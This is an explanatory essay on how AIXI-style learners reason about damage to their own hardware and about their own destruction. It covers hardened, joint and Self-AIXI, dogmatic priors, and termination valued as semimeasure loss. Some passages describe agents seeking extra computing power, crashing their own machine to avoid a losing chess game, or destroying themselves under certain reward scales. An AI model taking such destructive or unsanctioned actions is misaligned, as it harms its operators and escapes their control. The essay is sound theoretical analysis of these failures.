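Another objection is that hardened AIXI might conclude that it is a passive observer whose choices never matter. The physics of the chip produces every action, whether or not anyone tampers with it, so a program that simulates the chip might predict all the robot's actions without using AIXI's choices as input. Wyeth thinks this is unlikely, because a learner's actions are very hard to predict from physics, while hardened AIXI computes a* with certainty, and says that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". Suppose that a program simulating the chip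 gives each action a probability of 0.9 and a program using a* gives it 1. After 1,000 steps, the first program's weight has fallen by a factor of about 2^152 relative to the second's. When someone tampers with the chip, a* stops predicting the robot's movements and the program simulating the chip gains the advantage.

This seems right to me for an ideal learner, but Wyeth has reservations about real ones.

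A physical machine would only approximate the best action, and its approximation would improve with more computing power. After an upgrade, the machine might recompute its past choices, find better ones, and conclude that something had corrupted the choices it made. It might then seek more computing power to reduce the corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way. But the mistake would matter for the reply from partial damage, because the machine would be learning about damage that never occurred.

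He also notes that hardened AIXI can learn about its place in the world only by seeing how interference affects its performance. It might not be able to suspect, just from having seen computers, that it runs on one. He is unsure of this and cannot think of a case where it would cause trouble. Hardened AIXI also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer. Despite these doubts, he expects fairly small changes to AIXI to be enough in practice, given some early guidance.

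### Learners that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI keeps the actions outside its programs and moves the corruption into the environment. Wyeth and Hutter examined the more direct approach of having the programs print the actions as well as the percepts, and they call the resulting learner joint AIXI. A program could then print "R" after each touch of the probe and gain weight by predicting correctly.

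AIXI's programs are computable but AIXI is not, so none of its programs can reproduce its behavior exactly. Because the history comes partly from a process outside the hypothesis class, the usual proofs that the learner's predictions improve no longer apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They tested joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, where the learner sends a 0 or a 1, gets the same number back as its reward, and observes nothing else. Adapting an earlier result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they showed that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from ever settling on the copying rule. Its probability for the correct reward keeps dropping noticeably below 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks to 0. Ordinary AIXI does learn the rule, because the copying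 program has a fixed weight from the start and never makes a mistake, which keeps the probability of the whole series above that weight.

The failure has a curious form. The universal distribution that joint AIXI uses can give the possible next symbols a total probability of less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Suppose it gives 0.60 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one, and leaves 0.39 unassigned. Normalization divides each probability by the total:

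$$\hat\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_x \xi(x \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here ξ is the universal distribution and x runs over the possible next symbols. The correct reward now gets 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that after normalization, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the adversary picks. So in the copying environment, most of the missing probability had gone to the sequence stopping, and hardly any to the wrong reward.

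Joint AIXI might still be able to learn from tampering. The adversary's sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce it. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, so it does not apply if the robot's percepts depend on chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to those cases. It also concerns percepts, whereas learning from tampering means learning that a probe changes the robot's actions, and they found no useful guarantee for actions. Even if joint AIXI learned to predict that radiation would corrupt its actions, it would still plan by choosing the best action at every future step, so the irradiated robot could ignore that prediction when it plans.

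Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also uses programs that generate whole histories, but he treats the learner's own actions as interventions, so the learner updates only on the world's responses. If a probe flipped one of these actions and the memory stored the flipped version, the learner would learn nothing from the flip itself.

A learner benefits from predicting its own misbehavior only if it uses the prediction when it plans, as the agent Self-AIXI does. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* to replace AIXI's computationally demanding planning with learning. It assigns weights to the policies it might be following, as it does to possible environments, and updates the policy weights on the actions it sees itself take. It then picks the best present action, assuming that its later actions will follow the policies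 it has found likely. A Self-AIXI that cleaned up nuclear sites could learn that it tends to drive into walls in a certain room, and count that against going in. Storing the corrupted actions misleads the usual version of AIXI, but Self-AIXI needs them to learn how it misbehaves.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. They gave no example where this holds. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) gave one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers programs' queries about what programs will do, including programs that query it. For some of these oracles, a computer can approximate the answers ever more closely, but it can't determine how close they are.

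No one has proven the second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth thinks it more or less assumes the conclusion. He gives an example, suggested by a researcher who goes by Diffractor, of an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI would jump in because it assumes it will make the best choice later. An agent that has to predict its own choices may not trust itself to swim, and if it never jumps in, it never finds out whether it would. Wyeth sees an unavoidable trade-off, because an agent that is certain it will carry out its plans cannot learn that something might corrupt its actions.

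Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines programs that print whole histories with a reflective oracle and planning one step at a time. If the environment, the policy and the corruption all lie within its hypothesis class, it learns to predict its own corrupted behavior. If the corruption also gives every action a fixed minimum chance of happening at each step, its estimates of each action's value become correct in the long run. This second condition is awkward for the anvil problem, because a robot that can take any action by accident, with an anvil always within reach, will eventually drop it. Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent performs nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked that theorem as broken.

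Hutter has continued in this direction with Meulemans, Nasser and other colleagues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are entire universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent can take its own behavior as evidence about similar agents, and the paper's main results concern cooperation between such agents. As for hardened AIXI, none of the posts Wyeth published between August 2025 and August 2026 mentions action corruption in its title. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he grants that critics have strong objections about embedded agency but suggests that these may be less relevant in slower scenarios.

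## Extending the law from partial damage to total destruction

Many laws of damage agree about every case that a learner can survive and disagree about the anvil.

### Eight pixels

Suppose a learner's camera has eight pixels, mounted on the chip that runs the learner. A hammer can hit the pixels one at a time or all together. Each pixel it hits stays dark, and the reward at each step is the share of pixels that still work. The chip survives as long as at least one pixel works.

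Law 1 applies this rule to all eight pixels, so it predicts a black image and a reward of 0 once the hammer has hit the last one. Law 2 is the same, except that hitting all eight brings back full vision and a reward of 1 for good. (In reality the percepts would stop, which neither law allows for.)

| Pixels hit so far | Reward under Law 1 | Reward under Law 2 | Can the learner check? |
|---|---|---|---|
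| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | No |

Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two laws after any history h:

$$\frac{P(L_1\mid h)}{P(L_2\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid L_1)}{P(h\mid L_2)}\times\frac{P(L_1)}{P(L_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how well the laws predicted the history. A learner that is still calculating has at least one working pixel, and both laws predict the same percepts as long as that is true, so the fraction is 1. If the exception in Law 2 takes 12 extra bits, the odds start at 2¹², or 4,096, to 1 in favor of Law 1 and stay there however many pixels the learner loses.

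The learner can still learn something about the last pixel from partial damage. A law that predicts the fourth hit will restore full vision is refuted when it doesn't. A program that gives every hit an even chance of restoring full vision loses half its weight, relative to Law 1, each time a hit fails to do so. After seven such hits, it has 1/128 of its original relative weight. Partial damage therefore rules out or weakens laws that predict restored vision and treat the last pixel like the others, but it doesn't change the relative weight of a law that makes an exception only for the last pixel.

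If the learner considers only Law 1 and Law 2, hitting all eight pixels has an expected reward of 1/4,097 per step, or about 0.00024. Keeping a single working pixel earns 0.125, about 512 times as much, so the learner refrains as long as it can count on keeping one. With one working pixel left, it would gamble only if the exception took 2 bits or fewer to describe. With four, it would gamble only if Law 2 were shorter than Law 1.

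A learner with almost nothing to lose behaves differently. Suppose it has a million steps left and expects its last pixel to wear out after 1,000 of them. Wear doesn't trigger the exception in Law 2, which requires a hit. The learner expects a total of about 244 points if it hits the pixel and 125 if it doesn't, so it hits the pixel.

### Other exceptions and other languages

Law 2 is only one of the programs that predict a good outcome. Others might predict that half the pixels come back, that the learner moves to a new camera, or that it receives the top reward with no image at all. The learner adds up all of them. Suppose another hundred exceptions take 14 bits each and also lead to a permanent reward of 1. Each has a quarter of Law 2's weight, so together with Law 2 they have 26 times its weight, and the expected reward from hitting everything rises from 0.00024 to about 0.006. That is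 still far below 0.125. It would take nearly 600 exceptions as short as the one in Law 2 to make hitting everything worthwhile for a learner with one pixel left. Exceptions that lead to smaller rewards add less, and other programs that predict a reward of 0 lower the total. Nobody can calculate the real sum, because AIXI's weights are uncomputable.

The 12-bit figure also depends on the programming language. AIXI measures a program's length on a universal computer that its designers must choose. On a computer with a built-in command for restoring dead cameras, Law 2 could be shorter than Law 1.

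For pure prediction, the choice of universal computer matters little, because it changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. But this bound helps little if the first wrong prediction kills the learner. For agents that act, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows that no comparable guarantee exists. The proof uses the same fixed odds as the eight pixels.

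Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior ξ and any computable policy π. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. Their new prior, for any small number ε, is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While an agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 1/4,096, the odds are 4,096 to 1 and the limit is 1/4,097, the same numbers as for the camera. AIXI then follows π as long as its expected reward under ξ for doing so is above ε. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

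If the policy π is "never touch the anvil", AIXI is perfectly safe. If π is "drop the anvil at step 100", AIXI drops it, provided that ξ expected more than ε from doing so, because AIXI believes that holding back leads to hell. Both priors are universal, since universality only requires giving every computable environment some weight.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof so that ξ itself no longer has to be one of the possible environments. The new proof pairs every environment with a second one that has much more weight. The second environment behaves identically while the agent follows π, but punishes the agent forever if it deviates. Law 1 and Law 2 form the same kind of pair, with a reward in place of the punishment.

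Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but found no satisfactory test of naturalness to rule them out. The physicist Markus Müller had looked for one by weighting universal computers according to how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stable distribution he needed does not exist. Another option is to require short translations to and from a reference computer, but somebody has to choose the reference, and the test might still allow computers that favor dropping the anvil. With ε = 1/4,096, the dogmatic computer needs at most 12 extra bits to run the ordinary one's programs. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is short if π is "drop the anvil".

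These theorems prove that some universal priors are disastrous, but they give no reason to expect one from an ordinary programming language. In most languages, a rule for eight pixels is shorter than the same rule with an exception, so Law 1 is a reasonable bet. That bet depends on the choice of language, though, and the learner can't improve it by surviving longer.

### Whether simplicity favors the plain law

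Bensinger and his critics disagreed about which laws a simplicity prior would favor in a realistic case. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia gives the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and says one of the learner's top predictions should be 2, followed by zeros forever. Rob answers that the change from 2 to 0 is too mild. He says predicting that the sequence ends is like predicting that the next item will be "pineapple" when every item so far has been a number. Xia replies that endless zeros are enough, and that the learner could surely treat at least some deaths the same way.

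Xia's example is a little less helpful than it looks. The shortest rule for the sequence is probably "subtract 2", which gives −2 after 0. To produce endless zeros, a program also needs a small exception that stops the numbers from falling below 0. A rule for the camera doesn't need this exception, because the camera can't have fewer than zero working pixels.

Rob Bensinger's main objection is that real experience looks nothing like a countdown. By the time AIXI reaches a cliff, it has a long, complicated history of observations and rewards, in which every run of zeros eventually gave way to a one and every punishment eventually stopped. Bensinger thinks it "exceedingly unlikely" that the shortest program for this history will predict zeros forever after the jump. He compares AIXI's situation to that of someone who keeps getting burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast,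 and who would hardly conclude that another attempt will end the universe.

The tangle itself is not much of a problem. AIXI's programs take its actions as input, so the learner has to predict what follows a hammer blow, not continue one long curve through time. In the camera example, every blow has lowered the reward by an eighth of the maximum, whatever else was going on. The toast comparison works as an objection to predicting that everything ends, because a few burns don't prepare a learner for that. But predicting a completely black image is a much smaller step for a learner that has seen seven pixels go black.

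Bensinger's point about zeros giving way to ones is stronger, and it affects the training that Xia recommends. None of the eight pixels ever recovered, so a learner with that camera has good reason to expect darkness to last. But if the teacher of Hutter's household robot repaired its elbow, knee and gripper, a short law that fits the robot's history is that damage lowers the reward until the teacher repairs it. This law predicts that the anvil, too, will lower the reward only until the teacher repairs the damage. Designers who undo all harmless tampering may therefore teach the learner that damage is temporary. To teach it that damage can be permanent, they would have to leave some of the damage unrepaired.

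Bensinger also argues from program length. Suppose that designers add a special "death" output. A program that prints the learner's past and then "death" forever will, he argues, always be longer than at least one program that prints the same past and then more of the same. This is plausible for an output the learner has never seen, but less so for a black image and a reward of 0 when the learner has already watched most of the image turn black, because the program can reuse a rule it already contains.

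Even where Bensinger is right that predicting an endless blank takes a longer program, it doesn't follow that AIXI would drop the anvil. The shorter program might predict meaningless noise and a reward of 0.01, which would deter AIXI almost as much as a blank stream. AIXI would prefer to drop the anvil only if the programs that predict a high reward afterwards had enough combined weight, and Bensinger's point about length doesn't show that any of those programs are simple.

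### The better place

Bensinger suggests some pleasant alternatives, such as a clearer view without a gritty lens or more strength without a clumsy body. He compares these hopes to the belief that brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction of the brain frees it to go to a better place. People who believe this accept the evidence from partial damage but draw the opposite conclusion about total destruction, as in Law 2.

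The learner can test its theories about the lens more fully than its theories about the body. If AIXI thinks of its lens as a dirty window, it can unscrew the lens and look. The image blurs, which refutes the theory without destroying AIXI. A theory that the view improves only when the camera is removed too would still fit this result, but it is longer. Removing an arm similarly tests whether arms get in the way of lifting. But however many parts the learner removes, it can never test a theory about removing all of them.

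Commenting under *The Problem with AIXI*, Tyrrell McAllister asked why AIXI should favor the hypothesis that dropping the anvil on its brain leads to a better place. He wrote that AIXI would also consider the hypothesis that smashing the brain makes it harder to steer the future. A learner that had watched the world for long enough should have noticed that it does better when a certain brain and body are in good working order. McAllister thinks people are far more confident in the better place than their evidence justifies, and he expects a Solomonoff learner to do "a much better job" of weighing that evidence.

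He may well be right about the outcome, but AIXI's skill at weighing evidence can't be the reason. If both theories fit everything that survivors have seen, the evidence favors neither. AIXI would be more sober than people only because it ranks theories by length instead of by how comforting they are, and this helps only if the better place takes extra code to describe.

The comparison with people may also be weaker than Bensinger suggests. The commenter V_V pointed out that religious people don't drop anvils on their heads to free their minds. Lumifer answered that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide and threaten those who commit it with a worse afterlife. V_V replied that this doesn't explain why believers also wear helmets, go to the hospital and spend a lot of money to stay alive. That seems right, though evolution gave people a fear of death that doesn't depend on what they believe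 about an afterlife, and AIXI would have no such fear.

### The price of an exemption

Cyan made the most direct case that predicting a better place after destruction takes extra code. As a learner finds out how the world works, it rules out most programs with strange physics because they make wrong predictions. A program that uses ordinary physics, except that it predicts something wonderful after the learner smashes itself, has to treat one part of the universe as special. Cyan argued that this makes it longer than a program without the exception, and asked Bensinger why he was so sure that the wrong view of the world was the simpler one.

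itaibn0 objected that every program with any weight already treats that chunk as special. AIXI considers a simulated universe only because some part of it matches AIXI's actions and percepts, so the program has to pick out that part. Cyan answered that a learner can discover this kind of specialness, and that it agrees with ordinary physics, whereas an exemption from physics is simply false.

Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to locate the learner's camera and motors in the simulated world. It needs these 1,200 bits with or without an exemption. An exemption that described the hardware from scratch would add another 200 bits, plus perhaps 12 for the rule about what happens when the hardware breaks. But the program has already located the hardware, so the exemption can refer back to it and add only the 12. Given itaibn0's point, the exemption is therefore much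 shorter and the odds against it are 4,096 to 1 instead of 2²¹² to 1, though Cyan is still right that it adds some length.

V_V described a program with no exemption. It carries out AIXI's next action, then ignores all later ones and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT that runs inside the simulated world. If the next action drops an anvil on AGENT, nothing in the simulation is left to earn reward, so the reward falls. AIXI can learn from such a program that dropping the anvil lowers the reward. For AIXI itself, AGENT could only be a mixture of computable approximations, but V_V was not sure that this is a serious problem.

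Bensinger replied to Cyan that AIXI can simulate a scientist who understands all this, but that the scientist's program may not get a reasonable prior probability. For every program that models the hardware realistically, he expects there to be simpler programs that reproduce the same past but make unrealistic predictions. Neither side calculated the programs' lengths, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

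Another difficulty arises even without an exemption, because a program that simulates the wreck faithfully still has to turn it into a percept. Suppose the learner's reward arrives on a wire that carries 5 volts for a reward of 0 and 0 volts for a reward of 1. The crushed wire carries 0 volts, so a program with ordinary physics outputs a reward of 1 at every step after the anvil lands. The simplest law available therefore leads the learner to expect maximum reward after its destruction. Designers can avoid this particular problem by wiring the machine so that 0 volts means a reward of 0.

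Watching another machine die also makes a law that exempts the learner from destruction more complex, but only slightly. The commenter matheist imagined several copies of AIXItl in one room, each able to read the others' percepts through a jack. Somebody drops an anvil on one copy, and the rest read garbage from it. matheist thought that the simplest program for all the percepts would compute every copy in the same way, so the survivors would avoid anvils. cromulented had objected to an earlier version of this idea because watching a twin die doesn't interrupt the watcher's own percepts. In the camera example, the twin's death disproves the law that every machine regains full vision after losing its last pixel. It doesn't disprove a law that applies only to the learner's own camera, which takes just a few more bits to specify.

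### One agent in several cities

itaibn0's case of one AIXI running on machines in several cities removes the most obvious difference between partial damage and total destruction. Suppose there are eight cities with one machine in each, and that the reward is the share of cities where AIXI can still work. Accidents have destroyed seven of the machines, and AIXI has never seen the eighth go. itaibn0 asked whether such an agent would really behave irrationally about losing them all.

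The odds are the same as for the eight pixels, because the agent survives every loss except the last. But its evidence is much more similar to the event it has to predict. A pixel is a small part of a camera, whereas each of the seven accidents destroyed a complete machine, with its sensors, motors, processor and memory. The agent can therefore apply what happened to those seven machines to the eighth, without having to guess how losing a processor compares with losing a pixel.

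The predicted percept is also familiar. itaibn0 explained that the agent's input joins the readings from all the machines, with some kind of blank for those that no longer work. After seven of the eight machines are lost, the agent has seen a blank in seven of the eight places, so it can predict a blank in the last one without a new symbol or rule.

Cyan's argument is strong here. An exemption has to count the surviving machines and change the rule when the count reaches zero. It can't just name a favored piece of hardware, because any of the eight machines might be the last. The commenter Slider gave an example of a law with such an exemption by quoting Obi-Wan Kenobi, who warns Darth Vader in *Star Wars* that striking him down will only make him more powerful. A law like this is easy to state, but it takes more bits than one without the exception.

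Bensinger's point about past zeros depends on whether anyone rebuilds the machines. If New York stays blank for a million steps, the agent has no reason to expect the last city to come back. But if engineers replace each of the first seven machines within a week, the agent has seven examples suggesting that the last one will be replaced too. Those examples would be good evidence as long as the engineers intended to rebuild the last machine and restore the agent from a backup.

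Two changes to the case make it less reassuring. In the first, the machines can take over one another's work, so losing seven of them costs no reward. The shortest law might then be that losing machines is harmless, and extending it to the last machine would be fatal, with no exception added to the law. A program that simulates the work in detail would still predict a loss of reward when no machine is left to do it. In the second change, which itaibn0 deliberately left out, somebody cuts the cables between the cities and the agent splits into several. itaibn0 did not claim to know whether these agents would learn to behave sensibly.

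The argument answers the claim that AIXI can't handle the prospect of its own destruction, provided some fairly mild conditions hold. Losing machines must lower the agent's reward, the losses must last, and the programming language must not allow an unusually short program for a law that exempts the last machine. Under these conditions, the agent protects its last machine for the same reason it protected the others.

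### Whether the fatal experiment is worth it

Even a learner that thinks Law 2 unlikely might want to test it. In Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes using small punishments to keep AIXI away from cliffs. Rob replies that AIXI might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom and do the "prudent, Bayesian, value-of-information thing" by jumping, because nobody has taught it to fear endless zeros.

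Information helps AIXI only by leading to better actions later. AIXI's formula already counts the rewards from those actions and adds no bonus for learning itself. Suppose a million steps remain and the camera has four working pixels, so the learner earns 0.5 per step. A lever has one chance in 4,097 of permanently restoring full vision. If it fails, the learner loses one step's reward and carries on as before. On average, pulling the lever loses about 0.5 points and gains about 122, so AIXI pulls it.

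Now suppose the learner can instead hit the four remaining pixels, with the same 1 in 4,097 chance of full vision and otherwise zeros forever. The expected total is about 244 points, compared with 500,000 for leaving the pixels alone. The lever was worth trying because the learner could go back to what it was doing before if the result was disappointing. With the hammer, it can use the result only if the result is good. Curiosity alone doesn't justify the experiment for a learner that maximizes expected reward.

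Rob's jump makes sense if the learner expects any loss to be temporary. Suppose its history of repairs leads it to assign a probability of 98.9 percent to ten dark steps followed by a repair, 1 percent to permanent full vision and 0.1 percent to permanent darkness. The chance of full vision adds 5,000 points to its expected score, while the risk of permanent darkness subtracts 500 and the ten dark steps subtract about 5, so AIXI swings the hammer. The calculation is correct given AIXI's belief, which it learned from small, temporary harms.

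A cautious learner can often get most of the information with less risk. In dankane's comment under the post, AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs match its own. To test whether BRAIN causes AIXI's effects on the world, AIXI makes a trivial change to BRAIN when little is at stake. It doesn't use an anvil, because it would lose a great deal if the theory were true. Bensinger found the scenario reasonable but said that AIXI would still treat BRAIN as a tool, and would be less careful with it than with something it considered itself. dankane replied that AIXI would expect its outputs to stop affecting its inputs if it lost BRAIN, which seemed reason enough for care. AIXI can't learn from the small test what happens after BRAIN is destroyed, but it can learn how much it may have to lose.

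The danger grows if designers make the learner explore more than maximizing expected reward requires. They have a reason to, because AIXI explores too little to overcome a bad prior. Meulemans and colleagues note that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can ease this problem. A learner that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With four dark pixels and only Law 1 and Law 2 to choose from, it picks Law 2 about once in 4,097 draws, and then it hits the rest. Surviving never lowers this chance, because the odds between the laws are fixed. After 4,097 draws, the learner has about a 37 percent chance of having survived.

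Leike and Hutter point out a similar problem with BayesExp, another version of AIXI with added exploration. In the long run, its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever universal computer the designers choose. To achieve this, it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter also doubt that this standard of performance is good, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where rewards are low and escape is impossible. Under Law 1, a learner that has smashed all eight pixels meets it perfectly, since every action now earns 0.

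## Predicting the end of observation

Law 1 and Law 2 both predict that the learner will perceive something after the hammer hits the last pixel, either darkness or a full image. But the chip breaks along with the last pixel, so the learner perceives nothing. A program can represent this by printing a blank stream, which is an unending run of identical empty observations, each with a reward. It can also stop printing, which ends the percept sequence and is called termination. The physical outcome is the same in both cases, but AIXI's formula may assign the two predictions different values, and this can decide whether AIXI drops the anvil.

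### Programs that halt and programs that hang

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia first suggests that AIXI already has a kind of death. The simplest version counts rewards only up to a final cycle, so it gives no weight to later experiences. Rob answers that the programmer sets the final cycle in advance, but a disaster can destroy AIXI long before then.

Xia then proposes a special "death" output, a 2 that programs could print alongside the usual 0s and 1s. Rob replies that this changes nothing, because AIXI would predict a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. Xia responds by suggesting that designers delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Xia adds that they might as well then include programs that halt, since a machine that stops supplying experiences is a good match for a body that stops computing them.

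Rob objects to halting, as he does to an endless "death" output, because it makes a program longer. A program can print AIXI's history without a halt instruction, so the shortest program that prints it will leave the instruction out. Rob therefore thinks AIXI will never strongly expect its percepts to end.

Wyeth corrected part of this in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*. Standard AIXI does consider histories that end, even if its programs have no halting instruction, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. He added that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but that it could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

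Two programs could each simulate the robot's laboratory, including the chip. The first reads and prints the voltage on the chip's input wire at every clock tick. After the anvil lands, it keeps printing the voltage on the crushed wire forever. The second runs the simulation until the chip registers a new percept, prints that percept, and repeats. After the anvil lands, the simulation continues, but the second program never prints again because the chip never registers another percept.

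Neither program has a special rule for anvils. The second predicts termination by following the same instructions as at every earlier step, so it needs no extra bits to do so. Bensinger is right that adding a halt instruction makes a program longer, but a program can also end the percept sequence without one. Which program is shorter depends on the programming language and on how the chip receives its percepts. The second program also predicts that the laboratory continues without the robot, whereas Bensinger described programs that halt as predicting that everything ends.

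AIXI's designers cannot exclude programs that stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs will always make a next prediction.

### The specialist's answer

The specialist who defended AIXI's ability to represent swapped arms thought none of this matters much. He saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black" or "nothing", with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable version of such a stream, and he found it a little arbitrary to call some of them death. If the fixed reward is the worst possible, AIXI will avoid the blank stream just as it would avoid an end it fully understood.

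He allowed, however, that the fixed reward might be neutral instead of the worst possible. A robot that expects a bad day tomorrow would then prefer the blank to going on, whereas it would prefer going on to receiving the worst possible reward forever. Every percept in a blank stream includes a reward, so a program that prints such a stream has to specify what the reward is. A program that stops printing supplies no reward after it stops, but AIXI still has to compare termination with its other options.

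### Missing probability as the chance of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what value AIXI gives to termination. They started from the fact that the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, the same gap that affected joint AIXI's predictions.

Suppose the robot is considering the anvil and three programs remain. After the anvil drops, program A prints a reward of 1 and has probability 0.6. Program B prints a black image and a reward of 0 and has probability 0.3. Program C never prints again and has probability 0.1. The possible percepts then have a total probability of 0.9. A distribution that can fall short of 1 in this way is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss is

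$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where e runs over the possible next percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret this number as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step. An agent, in this theory, is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input, and the agent never acts again. The definition is very general, because some semimeasure matches any series of death probabilities, such as 0.1 at this step and 0.5 at the next.

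Death could also be a state that the agent enters and never leaves. To compare the two ideas, Martin and colleagues took an arbitrary environment μ and built a second environment, μ′, with one additional percept. This death percept has a reward of 0 and is assigned whatever probability μ leaves unassigned, so the probabilities in μ′ add up to 1. Once the agent receives the death percept, it receives the same percept at every later step.

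They proved that every policy has the same value in both environments. Leaving out a constant factor, the value of a policy from step t onward is

$$V = \sum_{k\ge t}\;\sum_{e_{t:k}}\gamma_k\,r_k\,\mu(e_{t:k}\mid h,a_{t:k})$$

where γₖ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Each term is a reward multiplied by the probability of still receiving percepts when it arrives. In μ′, the percept sequences without a death percept have the same probabilities as in μ, so they add the same amount. Sequences that have reached the death percept add a reward of 0 multiplied by some probability, which is nothing. The two sums are therefore equal.

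In the example, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of 0.6 for the next step, whether program C stops printing or prints a blank with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. This supports both the specialist and Xia, as long as the right reward for the blank is 0.

Hutter's original formula counts only programs that print every percept up to the final cycle, so a program that prints nine rewards of 1 and then stops contributes nothing. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter describe this kind of value as conditioning on surviving forever, and show that an agent using it doesn't maximize expected reward when the percept probabilities sum to less than 1. Such an agent would choose ten steps with a reward of 0.1 each over nine steps with a reward of 1 each followed by certain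 termination. Martin and colleagues use the newer definition, which counts each reward as it arrives. An action that ends the percepts immediately is worth 0 under both definitions.

### Where zero lies on the scale

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because the best option stays the best. Martin and colleagues found that this fails when the percepts can end, because the rewards shift but the value of termination stays at 0.

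They proved two results for AIMU, the agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, AIMU avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, AIMU takes it. Both results assume that at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise all actions would be equally good. The results follow because a fatal action has a value of exactly 0, which is less than any positive value and more than any negative one.

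Leaving the anvil alone earned the robot 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would earn it −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 0. If the robot is certain that dropping the anvil will end its percepts, it leaves the anvil alone on the first scale and drops it on the second, even though its beliefs about the world and its preferences among percepts are the same in both cases.

The camera with eight pixels shows what this does to the reply from partial damage.

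| State of the camera | Reward per step, scale from 0 to 1 | Reward per step, scale from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels work | 1 | 0 |
| 4 pixels work | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 pixel works | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| No pixels work, blank stream with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Termination | 0 | 0 |

On both scales, the learner infers from its damage that each lost pixel lowers the reward at each step by an eighth of a point. On the first scale, this law predicts a reward of 0 once the last pixel is lost. Termination is also worth 0, so it makes no difference which of the two the learner expects. On the second scale, termination is worth as much as an undamaged camera. Each lost pixel lowers the value of continuing without changing the value of termination, so partial damage gives the learner more reason to seek destruction.

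The learner may hit its last working pixel even if it isn't sure that this will end its percepts. Suppose it has one working pixel on the second scale, and it predicts that hitting that pixel will end its percepts with probability p and otherwise leave a permanent blank at −1. Hitting the pixel is then worth −(1 − p) per step, compared with −0.875 for leaving it alone, so the learner hits it if p is more than 1/8. With four working pixels, p would have to be more than 1/2. A badly damaged learner therefore needs less confidence that its percepts will end before it destroys what remains.

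Reward scales with both positive and negative values, like the chess rewards of +1 and −1, also cause problems. If a chess program predicts that it will probably lose, and it can crash its own machine before the game ends, crashing has a value of 0 while playing on has a negative value, so it crashes the machine. Earlier damage would not have taught it to avoid this, however much there was, unless the damage had also changed its chances of winning.

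So Xia's inference needs an additional premise. From partial damage, the learner can learn how much reward it gets in states it survives, but not what termination is worth, because the formula fixes that value at 0. The lesson applies to destruction only if the learner can expect rewards above 0 while it survives. Designers can arrange this by using a reward scale without negative numbers. They can also add an explicit death percept to the learner's model and choose its reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of AIXI, designers can assign a value directly to each history that ends.

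Even when rewards range from 0 to 1, the learner treats death only as a loss of future reward. It will accept a one-in-ten chance of death if the gain is worth more than a tenth of the total reward it expects from staying safe. The theorem about AIMU rules out only certain and immediate death.

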